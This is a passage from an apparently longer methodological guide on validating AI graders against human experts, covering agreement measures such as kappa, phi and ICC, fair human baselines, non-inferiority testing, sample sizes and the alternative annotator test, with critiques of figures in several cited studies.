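Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of grades, and when there are only two grades, the two correlations are equal. The experts' 90 passes share an average rank of 45.5 and their 10 fails share 95.5. For the AI grader, the average ranks are 48.5 and 98.5. Replacing 0 and 1 with two other numbers is a change of units, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and doesn't affect Pearson's correlation.

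Kendall's correlation compares pairs of answers. The two graders put a pair in the same order when both failed one answer and both passed the other, which happens in 2 × 88 = 176 pairs. They put a pair in opposite orders when each failed the answer that the other passed, which happens in 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. The difference is 160, the numerator of phi. The experts gave the two answers different grades in 10 × 90 = 900 pairs, and the AI grader did so in 4 × 96 = 384. To adjust for ties, Kendall's correlation divides 160 by the square root of 900 × 384, which is about 588, the denominator of phi.

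Rao and Callison-Burch also surveyed 24 papers on AI graders. Those that reported several correlations mostly did so for scores on a scale, where the measures differ. The equality of the measures on pass-or-fail grades is therefore not a problem for most of these papers, but it becomes more relevant as more teams use pass-or-fail rubrics.

Like phi, kappa divides 160 by an average of two products, 10 × 96 = 960 and 90 × 4 = 360. Kappa uses the ordinary average, 660, while phi uses the geometric mean, 588. The geometric mean of two different positive numbers is always smaller than their ordinary average, so kappa can't exceed phi when agreement is better than chance. The two are equal only if the AI grader fails the same share of answers as the experts. In the example, kappa (0.24) is lower than phi (0.27) because the AI grader fails 4% of the answers and the experts fail 10%.

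If the AI grader had failed only the two bad answers, the gap between phi and kappa would be larger, with a phi of 0.43 and a kappa of 0.31. Rao and Callison-Burch treat the gap as a measure of how much the AI grader's pass or fail rate differs from the experts'. That works when the grader has some skill. But a grader that failed 40 of the 100 answers at random would typically have a phi and a kappa of about 0, and so no gap, despite failing four times as many answers as the experts.

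The gap also doesn't show whether the AI grader is stricter or more lenient than the experts. Suppose the experts had failed 4 answers, and the AI grader had caught 2 of them and wrongly failed 8 others. Raw agreement, kappa, alpha, AC1, phi and F1 would all be the same as before, though this grader is too strict and the original one is too lenient. Reporting the two fail rates is simpler, and printing the whole two-by-two table is better still, because readers can calculate everything else from it. Phi can't be calculated for a grader that passes everything, because the formula divides by zero. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend marking such cases as not available instead of dropping them or entering a zero.

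### When a grader answers "cannot assess"

Many rubrics let a grader answer "cannot assess" when an item doesn't contain enough information to judge. Rao and Callison-Burch describe three common ways to handle these answers: drop the items, count the answers as fails, or keep "cannot assess" as a third grade.

Suppose the AI grader in the example had answered "cannot assess" for the eight bad answers it passed, and the rest of the table stayed the same.

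| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the items | 92 | 98% | 0.66 |
| Count it as a fail | 100 | 98% | 0.90 |
| Keep it as a third grade | 100 | 90% | 0.51 |

How to count the answers that the AI grader declines to judge depends on what will happen to them in use. If an expert will read them all, counting them as fails makes sense, because a fail and a declined judgment both send the answer to a person. Counted this way, the grader performs very well. If the team will leave those answers out, dropping them from the validation matches the use, but the result applies only to the answers that remain. In this case, eight of the ten bad answers would be missing from the results, and a kappa of 0.66 would not show that.

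Rao and Callison-Burch give an example of 100 judgments in which the three treatments of "cannot assess" produce kappas of 0.42, 0.39 and 0.37. The differences are small because "cannot assess" falls fairly evenly over the other grades. They become large when the grader declines mainly on one kind of answer, so the write-up should also report how many items the AI grader declined and what kind they were. If a rubric also lists faults, counting "cannot assess" as "criterion not met" can raise an answer's score, because not meeting a fault criterion means not having the fault.

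Ties in a comparison of two answers raise the same problem, and they probably explain much of a widely applicable-sounding result about AI graders.

### An agreement of 85% beside a kappa of 0.48

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI graders from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. It used three existing sets of paired answers: MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons with human preferences; JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, which has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The study also covers the effect of answer order and changes in the graders' ranking, but its first finding is about kappa.

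On MT-Bench, graders' raw agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 79% to 85%, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 85% and 0.48. Kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for every grader. The gap averaged 39 points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement overstates a grader's ability by this much because it includes matches that occur by chance. They attribute the MT-Bench figures to its three possible verdicts, which they describe as balanced, so that chance agreement is about one third.

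The arithmetic doesn't work. With a raw agreement of 85% and chance agreement of one third,

kappa = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

For 85% raw agreement to give a chance-corrected score of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 71%. Two graders reach that level by chance only if both give most items the same one verdict, such as "pass", so the verdicts could not be balanced.

The paper's definitions suggest that the two figures come from different sets of items. Norman and colleagues calculate raw agreement only on pairs where the human verdict was not a tie. They state no such exclusion for kappa, which they describe as comparing each grader with the human labels, and their settings list MT-Bench as having three verdicts. If kappa had also left out ties, there would be only two human verdicts, chance agreement would be about one half, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about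 0.70, which doesn't match 0.48 either.

The figures make sense if kappa includes the ties. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. This check is rough, because GPT-4 is an older model and Zheng and colleagues counted its verdict as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers. But it suggests that including ties accounts for about 20 of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 17 or so.

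The other two benchmarks fit this explanation. When there are two equally common verdicts, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it is lower than raw agreement by the share of disagreements. Raw agreement averaged 91% on RewardBench and 79% on JudgeBench, so the expected gaps are 9 and 21 points. The reported gaps were 10 and 24. On MT-Bench, raw agreement averaged 83%, and with chance agreement of one third the expected gap is about 8 points, but the reported gap was 39.

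When two graders use the verdicts at similar rates, balanced labels make chance agreement as low as possible, although Norman and colleagues also write that balance raises it. The lopsided 100-answer table needs a large correction because its chance agreement is 87%.

The paper's advice to report kappa beside raw agreement is still good, and a kappa of 0.48 on three-way verdicts is still a modest result. But the paper doesn't establish that chance inflates agreement by 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench. Anyone comparing kappa with raw agreement should calculate both from the same items and treat ties the same way.

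### How items, scales and averages move the figure

An agreement figure can also change because the share of bad answers changes, even if the grader behaves the same way. Suppose the example grader still catches 20% of bad answers and wrongly fails 2.2% of good ones, but only 1% of the new answers are bad instead of 10%. Raw agreement rises from 90% to 97%, while kappa falls from 0.24 to about 0.11. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.59, even though more than nine in ten of the answers the grader fails are now good, up from half.

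The grading scale also affects agreement, though it is hard to say how much. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six AI graders scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Everyone could use fractions, so the longer scales didn't allow finer distinctions. The ICC between the students' and the AI graders' average scores was 0.85 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.81 on 0 to 10 and 0.84 on 0 to 100.

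The paper recommends the 0-to-5 scale based on average results, but with only 150 items and no confidence intervals, the difference between 0.85 and 0.84 could easily be noise. On MT-Bench, the 0-to-10 scale did best. The safer conclusion is that scores from different scales are not interchangeable. When the researchers converted each AI grader's scores to a common range, the average ICC between a grader's own scores on the three scales was 0.95 for judging toxic text but 0.74 on MT-Bench. Some of that inconsistency is probably unrelated to the scale, because the graders ran at a setting that makes their output vary between runs.

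The choice of items made a much larger difference. The 150 items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each. On the 0-to-5 scale, the ICC was between 0.86 and 0.91 for sentence similarity, toxicity and moral choices, but only 0.58 for news summaries, 0.57 for truthful answers and 0.52 for MT-Bench. The pooled ICC of 0.85 greatly overstates agreement on the last three. Pooling mixes items with very different typical scores, so an AI grader gets credit for telling a toxic sentence from a good chatbot reply, which nobody needs it to do.

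The ICC can be low even when errors are small. On MT-Bench, the AI graders' average score differed from the students' by only 8.5% of the scale, the smallest error of the six benchmarks, but the ICC was the lowest. This can happen when most answers get similar scores. A grader that gave every answer a 4 might be close each time without distinguishing better answers from worse ones. The small error is reassuring if the goal is to estimate a chatbot's average score, but the ICC is the relevant figure for choosing between two good replies.

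Pooling can also mislead with pass-or-fail criteria. Suppose a rubric has two criteria and the experts judge 50 answers on each. They pass 45 answers on the easy criterion and 5 on the hard one. An AI grader that passes everything on the easy criterion and fails everything on the hard one, without reading any answers, has a raw agreement of 90% and a pooled kappa of 0.80. Its kappa on each criterion is 0. Rao and Callison-Burch call the pooled calculation micro-averaging and the average of separate figures macro-averaging. They also describe a third option, combining each answer's criteria into one overall grade before comparing, and recommend reporting all three when a rubric has more than a handful of criteria.

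Averaging over graders usually raises agreement, because individual quirks partly cancel out. In the grading-scale study, the ICC of 0.85 compares the average of 12 people with the average of six AI graders. Individually, the AI graders had ICCs between 0.60 and 0.82 with the students' average. A team that plans to use only one of them should report that grader's ICC.

Averaging over items has a similar effect. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) mainly examines whether models behave as they describe themselves. For the study, 151 crowd workers and a panel of three AI graders rated 300 responses from 25 models on five traits, such as how guarded or bold the response was. For individual responses, the correlation between the human and AI ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 across traits, and the ICC from 0.12 to 0.51. When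 Contreras averaged the ratings for each model and compared the 25 averages, the correlations rose to between 0.38 and 0.78.

For boldness, the ICC was 0.16 on single responses, and the correlation was 0.57 between models. So the AI panel could roughly rank the models by boldness but was nearly useless for judging how bold a particular response was. Part of the weakness came from the human ratings, since most responses had only a few and the raters often disagreed. Averaging removes much of that noise, but not a bias that affects all of a model's responses, such as a preference for its style. A higher correlation between models therefore doesn't prove that the individual ratings are sound.

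Both sets of figures may also overstate agreement, because Contreras chose the 300 responses partly to cover low, middle and high AI scores. This widens the range of scores, which tends to raise correlations. With 25 models, the estimates are also imprecise, and the lowest correlation, 0.38 for deference, was not statistically significant. A team that only wants to rank models can reasonably use the model-level figure. If it will act on individual grades, for example by blocking a reply or failing a student, it needs the item-level figure.

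## Comparing the AI grader with human experts fairly

Most teams compare an AI grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. GDPval, for instance, reports 66% agreement between its AI grader and experts, and 71% between experts. If the two figures are close, a team may call its AI grader human-level. That is reasonable when both figures come from the same kind of comparison, but many teams score the AI grader against an average of several experts and each expert against just one colleague.

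*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) validated the AI grader that had scored its participants' work by having three people score a sample of the same work. The paper reports the average correlation between pairs of these people, next to the AI grader's correlation with their consensus. It calls human agreement the "practical ceiling", arguing that nobody can expect an AI grader to agree with people more than they agree among themselves. But even an ordinary fourth person's correlation with the consensus would usually be above that ceiling.

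*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* has the same mismatch. Its pass-or-fail grader had a kappa of 0.82 with the experts' combined grade, while pairs of experts had kappas of 0.82 to 0.91. The AI grader therefore only reached the bottom of the human range, even though the combined grade is an easier target. The paper also compares its AI graders with each expert separately, which is fairer, and gets kappas of 0.66 to 0.88, against 0.62 to 0.91 for pairs of experts across the three kinds of grade. The paper's conclusion may well be right, but its main comparison doesn't establish it.

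### Why an average is an easier target

Suppose an expert's score has a shared part, which reflects what all the experts see in an answer, and an individual part, which reflects things specific to that expert on that occasion, such as a misread sentence. If the scores are scaled so that each expert's variance is 1, and any two experts correlate at r, then the shared part has variance r and the individual part has variance 1 − r.

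Averaging K experts doesn't change the shared part, but the individual parts partly cancel, which divides their variance by K. The variance of the average is therefore r + (1 − r)/K. One more equally good expert has only the shared part in common with that average, so their covariance is r. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the new expert's correlation with the average:

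r / √(r + (1 − r)/K) = r√K / √(1 + (K − 1)r)

| Correlation between two experts | New expert with the mean of 3 | With the mean of 5 | With the mean of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

If experts correlate with one another at 0.5, an ordinary seventeenth expert would correlate at 0.69 with the average of the other sixteen. The usual comparison sets that 0.69 against the 0.5 between individual experts, so this person would appear to exceed human performance. The ceiling is higher still, at 0.97, which is how well a grader would correlate with the same average if it perfectly reproduced the part of their judgments that the experts share.

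Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured the effect using 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people. For task quality, five AI graders had an average correlation of 0.418 with a single person, which is 12% below the 0.474 correlation between two people. The AI graders' average correlation with the mean of the three people was 0.519, which could make them seem better than the human graders. By the formula, averaging the experts' scores multiplies any grader's typical correlation with one expert by √K / √(1 + (K − 1)r). This turns the AI graders' 0.418 into 0.519, and it would turn a fourth person's 0.474 into 0.59. Mukherjee and colleagues had to correct this comparison in their own paper, and they write that no other change since the submitted version affected its numbers as much.

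Averaging several AI graders also makes the comparison unfair, this time in the AI's favor. In the mismatched comparison, the average of the five AI graders beat a single person on all three criteria. When the researchers scored both against the same two-person average, the AI panel stayed ahead on task quality but fell behind on language and on spotting false statements. Even that comparison gave the AI panel an advantage, because it set five graders against one person.

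The formula also works for a much larger panel. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used 140 recordings of spoken English, each scored by about 80 trained raters. On average, two raters correlated with each other at 0.393, and one rater correlated with the consensus at 0.621, close to the 0.62 that the formula predicts. Uehara's own system, which combines speech timing with a language model's judgment of fluency, correlated with the consensus at 0.82. Uehara compared it with individual raters scored against the same consensus, because comparing 0.82 with 0.393 would greatly exaggerate the system's lead. The system beat 81% of the raters, and the median rater scored 0.73. The median is well above the average of 0.621, presumably because a few poor raters pull the average down, which would make the average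 rater easier to beat than the typical one.

When experts nearly always agree, the correction hardly matters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 responses, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.967. The formula raises this only to 0.98.

### Sixteen managers and one AI grader

The correction is much larger in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, March 2026), which tested how well AI models advise on business decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the advice from 1 to 5 on four criteria, such as whether it respected the stated constraints and whether a manager could act on it. To validate these grades, 16 practicing managers graded the advice on ten of the decisions using the same criteria, so each manager gave 40 scores.

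The AI grader's scores had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average. Over all 120 pairs of managers, the average correlation was 0.158. The paper concludes that the AI grader tracks the managers' combined opinion more consistently than any single manager tracks another. The word "any" is wrong, because the pairs ranged from −0.24 to 0.88. The larger problem is that 0.715 and 0.158 measure different things. For one more manager of the same quality, the formula gives

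0.158 × √16 / √(1 + 15 × 0.158) = 0.632 / 1.836 = 0.34

The fair benchmark is therefore about 0.34, more than double the published one, which shrinks the AI grader's lead from 0.56 to 0.37. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that the managers are equally good and that the correlation is an ordinary one, not a rank correlation. The researchers have all the individual scores, so they could calculate an exact benchmark by correlating each manager's scores with the average of the other 15 managers' scores.

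Expressing the remaining lead as a number of people makes its size easier to judge. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) does this with rater equivalence, the number of people whose scores must be averaged to match the AI grader's correlation with everyone else. In that study, which compared the two fairly, GPT-5 tracked the average of the other participants better than 29 of 36 individuals did, and its rater equivalence was about two.

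The same calculation for the managers gives 11 or 12. But with only 40 scores, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.715 runs from about 0.52 to 0.84, which corresponds to anywhere from three managers to more than eighty. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the 40 scores as independent when they come from only ten decisions.

The managers' low correlation may also be a poor measure of how much they disagreed. Their average score was 4.58 out of 5, and as with the ICC on MT-Bench, a narrow range of scores can keep the correlation low even when the differences are small. The AI grader scored much more harshly, averaging 3.53, and came within one point of the managers' average on only 57.5% of the scores. A program that gave every decision a 4 would be within one point whenever the managers' average was 3 or more, which was probably nearly always. The AI grader may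 be good at ranking advice, but its scores can't replace a manager's.

### Two ways to match the comparison

A team can make the comparison fair by leaving out one expert at a time. It scores that expert against the combined grade of the others, repeats this for every expert, and averages the results. This is the matched human baseline. The AI grader should face the same combined grades, because with a small panel even one extra expert makes the target easier. When experts correlate at 0.5, an ordinary expert scores 0.58 against the average of two others and 0.61 against the average of three. (The alternative annotator test also leaves out one expert at a time, and turns the result into a pass mark.)

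The other way is to compare the AI grader with each expert separately, without combining the experts' grades. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) did this for an AI grader that decides whether a model's response breaks a given rule. Six people were split into three pairs, and both people in each pair labeled the same 30 responses. The AI grader's kappa with individual people was 0.71, and the kappa between people was 0.76. These figures support the paper's claim that the AI grader is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. But the kappa between people is based on only 90 comparisons, so the true gap could be much larger or could favor the AI grader.

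### Three software-engineering datasets

The most thorough test of these comparisons is by He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They reanalyzed three published datasets in which several people had scored the same work, using the AI grader that each original study had found to be the best or among the best:

- 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, each with three human scores for content, conciseness and fluency. The AI grader was GPT-4-turbo.
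- 400 commit messages, which are the notes programmers attach to a change in code. Six volunteers scored how well each message said what had changed and why. The AI grader was GPT-4.
- 124 pieces of Java code that nine computer science students scored for readability. The AI grader was Mistral Large.

He and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha throughout, with the median of the human scores as the reference grade. In the table, "raw" is the alpha among all the people, and "matched" is the alpha between one person and the median of the others. The last two columns compare individuals rather than medians.

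| Task | AI with median | People, raw | People, matched | AI with one person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
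| Python summaries: fluency | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Commit messages: what | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The AI grader leads on two of the nine rows in the raw comparison, but both leads disappear in a fair one. On readability, Mistral Large's 0.28 is higher than the students' raw 0.23, but a left-out student scores 0.40. The formula for correlations also gives 0.40 for r = 0.23 and eight other students, although alphas and medians only roughly follow it. With 124 pieces of code, the gap between 0.28 and 0.40 isn't statistically significant. Mistral Large may be as good as a student at judging readability, but there is no longer any evidence here that it is better.

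On whether commit messages explain why a change was made, GPT-4's correlation of 0.75 is above the raw 0.69 but just below the matched 0.78. The original study compared GPT-4's correlation with the average of the six volunteers to the correlations between pairs of volunteers, and took the similar figures as evidence of comparable performance. That conclusion was nearly right for this question. When He and colleagues compared individuals, people led GPT-4 by only 0.04, though the confidence interval excluded zero, as it did on every other row except readability.

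He and colleagues then ran three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two systems in which several AI agents grade together. None of the five beat the original AI grader on more than four of the nine rows. The newer models scored 0.45 to 0.54 on what had changed in a commit, up from GPT-4's 0.41, but 0.60 to 0.64 on why it had changed, down from 0.75. The exception was readability, where the multi-agent systems scored 0.52 and 0.46, at or above the matched human baseline.

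This result may understate how well the newer models can grade. They used prompts that the original researchers had chosen for older models, and those researchers had picked the original graders for scoring well on the same data. Even so, a team that upgrades its grader model can't assume that agreement with people will rise, and should validate the new version again.

### Disputed items favor an outsider

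A team might expect an AI grader to be most useful on the items that divide its experts, and a simple analysis will often seem to confirm this. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, were the first to examine the pattern closely, by sorting items according to how much people agreed about them. One of their datasets asks whether one sentence follows from another, with five human labels per item. Claude 3 Sonnet produced these alphas:

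| Items | Share of items | People with each other | AI with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the AI grader looks as good as a person, but it seems much better than people on disputed items and clearly worse on items people find easy. Elangovan and colleagues concluded that noisy human labels create an illusion of human-level performance and recommended reporting agreement separately for each group of items.

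They also showed that a program giving random labels can look good on disputed items. If two people answer a yes-or-no question differently, their agreement is zero. A coin toss must match one of them, so on average it agrees with each person half the time, which is more than they agree with each other.

Part of the AI grader's lead in the table comes from scoring it against a majority, but He and colleagues found that a lead can remain even with the matched baseline, because of how the items were selected. Suppose three experts give an answer 2, 3 and 4, and the team classes it as disputed because the scores differ. The experts who gave 2 and 4 are each 1.5 points from the midpoint of the other two scores, and the expert who gave 3 matches it exactly, so the average miss is 1 point. An outsider who picks 2, 3 or 4 at random misses the same midpoints by 0.78 points on average. The outsider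 does better without knowing more than the experts, because the team chose the item for the spread in the experts' scores and didn't consider the outsider's score.

He and colleagues tested for this by putting a person in the AI grader's place. On code summaries where all three people gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo led the matched baseline by 0.43 in both languages. The researchers then held out one person's score and used only the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. The held-out person led by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python. On the same summaries and against the same two people, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. Its original lead was therefore not evidence that it judged disputed summaries better than a person would.

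Six volunteers judged each commit message, so the researchers could use a cleaner control for selection. Three volunteers decided which messages were disputed, and the other three supplied the human baseline. On disputed messages, GPT-4's raw lead in judging the "why" was 0.24. Matching the baseline cut it to 0.06, which was not statistically significant, and splitting the volunteers cut it to 0.03. GPT-4 kept a small, statistically significant lead of 0.07 over individual volunteers, but that comparison did not control for selection.

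Selection also makes people look more consistent than they are on the items where they agree. In Elangovan and colleagues' second row, their alpha is 1.00 by definition because the row includes only items on which they agreed. A sixth person would not have matched the other five every time. When He and colleagues let five volunteers pick out the commit messages they agreed on, the sixth volunteer's alpha with them was 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 still scored significantly lower. On readability, the same check reduced Mistral Large's shortfall on agreed items from 0.27 to 0.13, and the shortfall was no longer significant. A team that reports agreed and disputed items separately should therefore sort them using experts whose grades it leaves out of the human baseline.

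### What matching a low human figure can show

Matching the experts shows at best that an AI grader is interchangeable with one of them, so that swapping it for an expert would leave the agreement figure about the same. It doesn't show that either the AI grader or the experts grade accurately. This is true even when the experts barely agree with each other and it is fair to expect the AI grader to do only as well as they do.

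Suppose experts grade 100 answers, of which 40 are wrong but fluent. Each expert passes 60% of the fluent wrong answers and grades 90% of the other 60 answers correctly, so each is right on 70 of the 100. If their mistakes are otherwise independent, two experts agree on 70 answers. Now suppose an AI grader passes every fluent wrong answer and grades 50 of the other 60 correctly. It also agrees with each expert on 70 answers, but it is right on only 50. Even a perfectly matched comparison of these agreement rates shows a tie, because repeating the experts' most common mistake counts as agreement.

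Conversely, an AI grader that caught every fluent wrong answer would disagree with the experts on each one that fooled them. Its lower agreement might make it look worse than a human grader even though it was more accurate.

Even a score better than the experts' can mean little. He and colleagues propose a summary measure called Human-Ceiling Agreement, or HCA, which compares average distances between scores:

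HCA = sum of w × (random distance − AI distance) / sum of w × (random distance − human distance)

For each item, the three distances measure how far individual people's scores are from random scores, from the AI grader's score, and from one another. The weight w is the distance to random scores minus the distance between people, or zero if that is negative, so items people disagree on get little weight. A score of 0 means the grader does no better than random, and 1 means it agrees with people as closely as they agree with one another. GPT-4 scored 0.87 on the "why" of commit messages, while one of the multi-agent systems scored 1.13 on readability. He and colleagues warn that a score above 1 need not mean more accurate judgments. If two people give 2 and 4, they are two points apart, but a grader that gives 3 is only one point from each. A grader can therefore score above 1 by predicting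 the middle of human opinion, whether or not the middle is the right score.

Labels such as "human-like" blur the difference between how often an AI grader agrees with people and what kinds of mistakes it makes. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gave that label to AI graders whose kappa was close to the average between people, 0.801, and placed 27 of its 54 AI graders in the top tier. Two graders with the same kappa can make quite different mistakes, and one may make the same mistake every time.

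That difference matters once the grader has thousands of items to grade, because a repeated mistake doesn't average out. An AI grader can match one expert and still be a poor substitute for a panel. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, averaging more people's judgments substantially raised the correlation with the whole group, but averaging several runs of the AI grader raised it only modestly.

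Low agreement among human experts is also a reason to fix the items or the rubric before accepting that level of agreement as the AI grader's target. If the fixes work, human agreement will rise and the AI grader will have to meet a higher target.

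## Setting the pass mark and the number of expert grades

Once a team has a fair human baseline, it must decide how far below that baseline the AI grader may fall and how many expert grades it needs to check this. Many teams decide neither in advance. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), researchers commonly compare the model's ratings with expert ratings on a convenience sample, without justifying the sample's size.

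### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Suppose a team tests an AI grader on 50 answers. A left-out expert matches the other experts' combined grade on 43 of them (86%), and the AI grader matches it on 38 (76%). Both match on 34 answers, only the expert on 9, and only the AI grader on 4. A standard test for paired grades gives a p-value of about 0.27, so the team reports that the AI grader did not differ significantly from an expert.

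That is true, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 24 points worse to 4 points better. The AI grader might be slightly better than an expert or much worse, and 50 answers are too few to tell which. A significance test assumes that the two are equally good and rejects this only if the data strongly contradict it. Small samples rarely provide such strong evidence, so the easiest way to get "no significant difference" is to grade very few items.

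*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) avoids this mistake in a related setting. The researchers edited answers in ways meant to leave their quality unchanged, and people compared the versions on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. All eight average ratings were within 0.06 of 3, and none differed significantly from it. The paper notes that this alone is not evidence of equivalence, so the researchers also tested whether the averages lay within 0.30 of 3, a margin they had fixed beforehand, and all eight did.

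The appropriate test for an AI grader is usually a non-inferiority test, which drug trials use when a new treatment is cheaper or safer than the old one and only has to be nearly as good. The team first decides how much worse than an expert the AI grader may be, such as 10 points of agreement. It then calculates the confidence interval for the difference and accepts the grader only if the whole interval lies above −10. In the example, the interval reaches −24, so the grader fails because the team hasn't shown that it is good enough, although it may be.

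An equivalence test also sets an upper limit, so it can reject a grader for agreeing with the experts too well. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses one to test whether an AI grader is indistinguishable from a person, and bases the margin on how much agreement varies between groups of people. This approach makes sense for a study of human variation, but a team that just wants good grades has no reason to reject a grader for being better than expected.

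The team has to set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any grader passes if the team can choose the margin afterwards. The margin also largely determines how many answers the experts must grade. Suppose the AI grader and the expert are equally good, and on 26% of answers only one of them matches the reference, as in the example. The team then needs about 200 answers for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 10 points, and about 800 with a margin of 5.

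### How many items are enough

The uncertainty in an agreement rate shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many.

| Number | 95% interval around 85% agreement on this many items | Highest plausible miss rate if the grader catches all of this many failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±10 points | 6% |
| 100 | ±7 points | 3% |
| 200 | ±5 points | 1.5% |
| 400 | ±3.5 points | 0.7% |

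The last column depends on the number of failures, and a random sample may contain very few. If 100 answers include 10 serious failures and the AI grader catches all 10, its measured miss rate is zero. But a grader that misses 26% of serious failures would also catch all 10 about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05, so the team can rule out only miss rates above about 26%. To rule out miss rates above 5%, the team needs to see the grader catch all of 59 serious failures. If one answer in ten is a serious failure, experts would have to grade about 590 random answers to find that many, or the team would have to find failures some other way.

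These figures assume that each item is a separate piece of evidence. Criteria applied to the same answer usually aren't. If the AI grader misreads an answer, or the answer is in a style that fools it, it may get six criteria wrong at once. Suppose a team has 20 answers with 10 criteria each, and the grader's errors on the same answer correlate at 0.3. The standard correction divides the number of grades by

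1 + (criteria per answer − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

The 200 grades are then worth about 54 independent ones, and the interval around 85% agreement is nearly ±10 points instead of ±5. Adding criteria to the same 20 answers would hardly narrow the interval, because with a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of criteria would be worth no more than about 67 independent grades.

A team can calculate the interval without estimating the correlation by resampling whole answers, with all their criteria, instead of single grades. If several answers respond to the same question, the team can resample whole questions, and if several questions are about the same document, it can resample whole documents. When in doubt, the team should resample the largest unit whose grades could share a mistake.

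### The alternative annotator test

The best-known formal pass mark comes from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They wanted a yes-or-no answer to whether an AI grader can replace a human one, which an F1 score of 0.6 doesn't provide. The test works like this:

1. Leave out one expert, say Anna. For each item, measure how well her grade fits those of the remaining experts. For categories such as pass and fail, this is the share of them who gave the same grade. For scores, it depends on the distance from theirs.
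2. Measure in the same way how well the AI grader's grade fits the remaining experts' grades.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the AI grader fits at least as well as Anna, and the share on which Anna fits at least as well as the AI grader. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Anna's share, because the AI grader is cheaper. If the AI grader's share is significantly higher than what remains, it wins against Anna.
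5. Repeat this for every expert, correcting for the number of tests.
6. The AI grader passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Suppose there are 100 items. Anna fits the other experts better on 18, the AI grader fits them better on 12, and the two tie on 70. Counting ties for both, Anna's share is 88% and the AI grader's is 82%. With an allowance of 0.2, the AI grader's share has to be significantly higher than 68%. It is (p = 0.006), so the AI grader wins against Anna even though she did better. With an allowance of 0.1, its share has to be significantly higher than 78%, and it isn't (p = 0.23).

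Calderon and colleagues ask for at least three experts and at least 30 items per expert, and recommend 50 to 100 items. In their data, most models that passed with an allowance of 0.2 did so with fewer than 100 items, while an allowance of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets, though only four of the models could process the images in two of them. Without examples in the prompt, the models passed in 25 of 56 combinations of model and dataset. They passed in 14 of 22 combinations on the four datasets graded by crowd workers, but in only 2 of 18 on the three graded by people the researchers classed as experts, despite a larger allowance. The tasks also differed, so expertise may not fully explain the gap, but it fits Bavaresco and colleagues' finding that models agree more closely with non-experts than with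 experts. Adding four graded examples to the prompt helped most models, and two then passed on SummEval, where none had passed without examples.

Some of these results probably rest on less evidence than the item counts suggest. The test treats all 2,552 items in one dataset as independent, but they come from only about 116 news articles, with 22 yes-or-no questions about each.

### What the allowance lets through

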